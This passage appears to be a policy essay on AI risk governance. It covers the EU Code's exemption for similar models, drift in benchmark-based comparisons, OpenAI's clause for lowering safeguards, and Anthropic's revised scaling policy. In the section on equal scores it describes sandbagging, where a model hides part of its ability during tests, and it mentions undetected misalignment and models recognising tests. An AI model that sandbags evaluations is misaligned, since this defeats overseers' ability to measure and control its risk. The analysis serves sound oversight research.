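
The exemption therefore mostly removes outside scrutiny. That is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, and it might miss a difference that an outside tester would have noticed. The public may not learn that a company has used the exemption, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the company doesn't have to publish a summary. This will also make it hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the AI Office applies the rule. Companies are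 likely to consider using the exemption, since a template safety framework from METR (2025) has a section on similarly safe models.

Accepting models from before July 2025 as references resembles the American device rule, which allows chains of comparison to begin with products that nobody systematically assessed. The effect is probably smaller for AI. A current flagship model would far outscore the models of early 2025, so they couldn't serve as references for it.

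The Code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of it. On this reading, every comparison is with either a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025. But the Code doesn't state this explicitly, and a company could argue that its shorter assessment was complete for a model of that type.

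A separate exemption does rely on rivals' models. Under the Code, a developer has no security duties for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could get the better model for free. It also means that each time a company publishes the weights of a stronger model, developers no longer have to secure any closed model weaker than that one.

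### Equal scores and unequal risks

The benchmark condition is the easiest part of the EU rule to check, but two models with the same score can pose very different risks, partly because a test can become too easy. Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the Zero Energy network in every run they completed, so that result can't show whether the second is better at hacking. A developer that relied on such a test could keep rating new models as equal to earlier ones even as they became more dangerous.

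The tools and computing power that a model can use also matter. OpenAI describes Astra's Critical hacking ability as something it can do "with the right tools and access". Suppose two models each solve 30% of hacking tasks in a single attempt, but attackers can afford to run one only once per target and the other ten times. If the attempts are independent, the cheaper model succeeds at least once on 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of targets. The Code partly deals with this by treating new tools and extra computing power as reasons to update a model's report, even if the model hasn't changed.

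The level of access can matter just as much. The public version of Astra rarely completes requests to prove that a flaw is exploitable, while the version for vetted defenders usually does. A low score for the public version is a poor guide to what happens if someone steals the model, gets past the restrictions or obtains a defender's account.

A model may also perform differently in tests from how it performs in real conditions. OpenAI calls a model's ability and tendency to do this "sandbagging". Suppose one model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks and does so in the test, while another can solve 80% but hides a quarter of its ability. Both score 60%. OpenAI's answer is to draw out the hidden ability or use a cautious upper bound. If testers think a model could be hiding up to a quarter of its ability, they should treat a score of 60% as 80%.

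Sandbagging is a particular problem for the EU rule, because a model qualifies by scoring no higher than its predecessor, and hiding its ability makes that easier. The Code tells developers to use testing methods that minimise this kind of deception, but a tendency to deceive would count as a difference between the models only if it were known.

Developers also rely on how earlier models behaved. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that experience with its previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. This is some evidence, but a company has few earlier models to learn from. If ten had all turned out well, the chance of the next one going wrong could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, even if all the models were alike. The record could also look clean because tests missed a problem in the earlier models. Anthropic gives three other arguments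 for its conclusion, and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

### Ten small steps

Even a perfect measure of risk wouldn't prevent trouble if the reference moved with every release. Suppose that a company lets each model carry 10% more risk than the one before it, and that each new model then becomes the reference for the next. After *n* releases, the risk is:

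risk = original risk × 1.1ⁿ

If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases is 2.59 times the original, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10% at any release. OpenAI's recent models came out 8 and 11 weeks apart, and at that average pace ten releases would take less than two years.

The table shows the highest risk that each rule would allow, with the original model's risk as 1. In the last column, the company still compares each model with the previous one, but a cap forbids any model with more than 1.5 times the original risk.

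| Release | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original | Previous model, with a cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fourth | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Fifth | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Tenth | 2.59 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Random error in test scores can hide this drift. On a test of 100 questions, two models that score around 50% have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If each release gained 3 points, each could pass as equal to its predecessor, but the tenth successor would be 30 points better than the original. A direct comparison between those two would show the difference. A developer that wants to use the EU rule honestly should therefore keep the original model's results and run the same tests on each successor.

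The drawback of a fixed reference is that eventually every useful new model will exceed it. The company then has to assess the new model in full, as it should. But if the company approves that model and makes it the new reference, the drift can start again in bigger steps. Only a limit on the risk itself prevents this, and only if the company doesn't raise that limit whenever a model reaches it. The Code requires companies to define what risk they will accept and to go ahead only if a model stays within it. Companies choose the criteria themselves, so they could loosen them later, though they would have to record the change and give reasons.

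### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The EU rule requires a reference model whose risk is acceptable. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's model is *not* safe enough. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

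- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

There is a decent argument for such a clause. If criminals can get the same help from an unprotected model, refusing them achieves less, while the restrictions still get in the way of legitimate users. But this assumes that attackers would switch easily. Some won't know about the rival's model or have the hardware to run it, and someone only half-committed to an attack may give up when their usual chatbot refuses.

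The conditions are also weaker than they look. OpenAI decides what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk, and it can easily stay more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards. For example, if someone published a downloadable model as capable as Astra, users could remove all its safeguards, so nearly any restriction on Astra would be stricter. The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful of the three, because it would expose the decision to criticism.

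The clause is also at odds with OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, which OpenAI uses only to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous. When it decides how strict its safeguards should be, it can consider rivals' latest releases, so it is again using a moving baseline. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August and may remove the clause.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause and reorganised its whole policy around what its rivals do. The policy now has one list of measures the company plans to take whatever others do, and another of measures it recommends for the whole industry.

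Anthropic justifies this by pointing to a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can produce the result they would all prefer. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

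A further reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as many people thought. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from 2024, was broader and let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but under the new policy it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

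This matters most when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, which is surely the usual situation. That uncertainty now leaves weaker safeguards in place than it used to. For example, Anthropic no longer unilaterally promises to reach the level of security that could stop leading states from stealing its models, and now only recommends it.

The policy describes several situations in which rivals' behaviour would change what Anthropic does. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

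| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
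| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind, and may not be careful | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer |

The last row is the most important, because several companies are now close together and one careless rival is enough for the row to apply to Anthropic. That situation is also no longer a remote possibility. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude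 Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The promise in the first row covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as one it already has, so it could already apply if no rival were close. Whether Anthropic has to delay anything therefore depends on what it believes about its competitors.

Anthropic's policy handles marginal risk better than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what other companies' models already do. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and still goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its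 small share is a major reason for the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Readers of the explanation could at least see that the company considered the total risk too high.

### The case against Anthropic's change

GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which by its own account would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they value honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep.

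They still had serious objections. Dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A leading company that paused at its own expense would also have given credible evidence that the danger was real, which might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and might now weaken them without publishing more in return.

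Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding. GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and says some people trust Anthropic's commitments less as a result. It also notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't assess its conclusions. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't focus on whether the results were good.

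Anthropic's reasoning also has a problem that more transparency can't fix. Any developer can believe that it is the responsible one and that the world would be less safe if it fell behind. If three companies all believe this, none of them will pause, although at least two must be wrong about who is the most responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Comparing a company with its rivals can show that it is the best of them, but not that it is good enough.

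GovAI argued that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done some of this. Its draft bill leaked in the autumn, though Mowshowitz thought passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

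### Ten developers and one percentage point

Comparison with rivals can let risk build up across an industry even if no company's own models get riskier. Suppose the annual chance of some catastrophe is 1% without advanced AI, and ten developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each developer calls its contribution marginal, but together the models double the risk to 2%.

If each developer includes the models already released in its baseline, later models look better than earlier ones. When the risk starts at 1% and ten models each add 0.1 percentage points, the first raises it from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of 10%, while the tenth raises it from 1.9% to 2%, an increase of only about 5%. A fixed baseline, such as a world without any of the ten models, would show that each adds 0.1 points and that together they add a full point. Even then, the total could still grow, because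 each developer could pass a test that allowed 0.1 points.

Suppose instead that the ten models are substitutes, so that an attacker needs help from only one of them, and that their joint availability adds the same full point. Withdrawing one model would then change nothing, because the attacker would use another. Every developer could truthfully say that its marginal risk was zero, even though withdrawing all ten models would remove the whole point. OpenAI's clause is most tempting in this situation, because a company that lowers its safeguards really might not increase the total risk. All the companies would have to act together to reduce that risk.

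A cap on the total deals with both cases. If a regulator allowed AI to add no more than half a percentage point, five developers could each add 0.1 points, and the sixth would have to wait or build better safeguards. If the models were substitutes, the regulator would find that the group had exceeded the cap and could require all ten to improve their safeguards together. No single developer can apply such a cap, because it controls only its own models and doesn't know enough about the others. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

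Nobody can currently measure a tenth of a percentage point of catastrophic risk, so a real cap would have to be based on something testers can check. A regulator could ban the release of models above a certain hacking ability unless their safeguards withstood a fixed set of attacks. The regulator would also have to divide the allowance among developers. Giving it to the first five applicants would encourage companies that are already racing to move faster. Giving ten developers 0.05 points each would be fairer, but it would leave nothing for companies that applied later.
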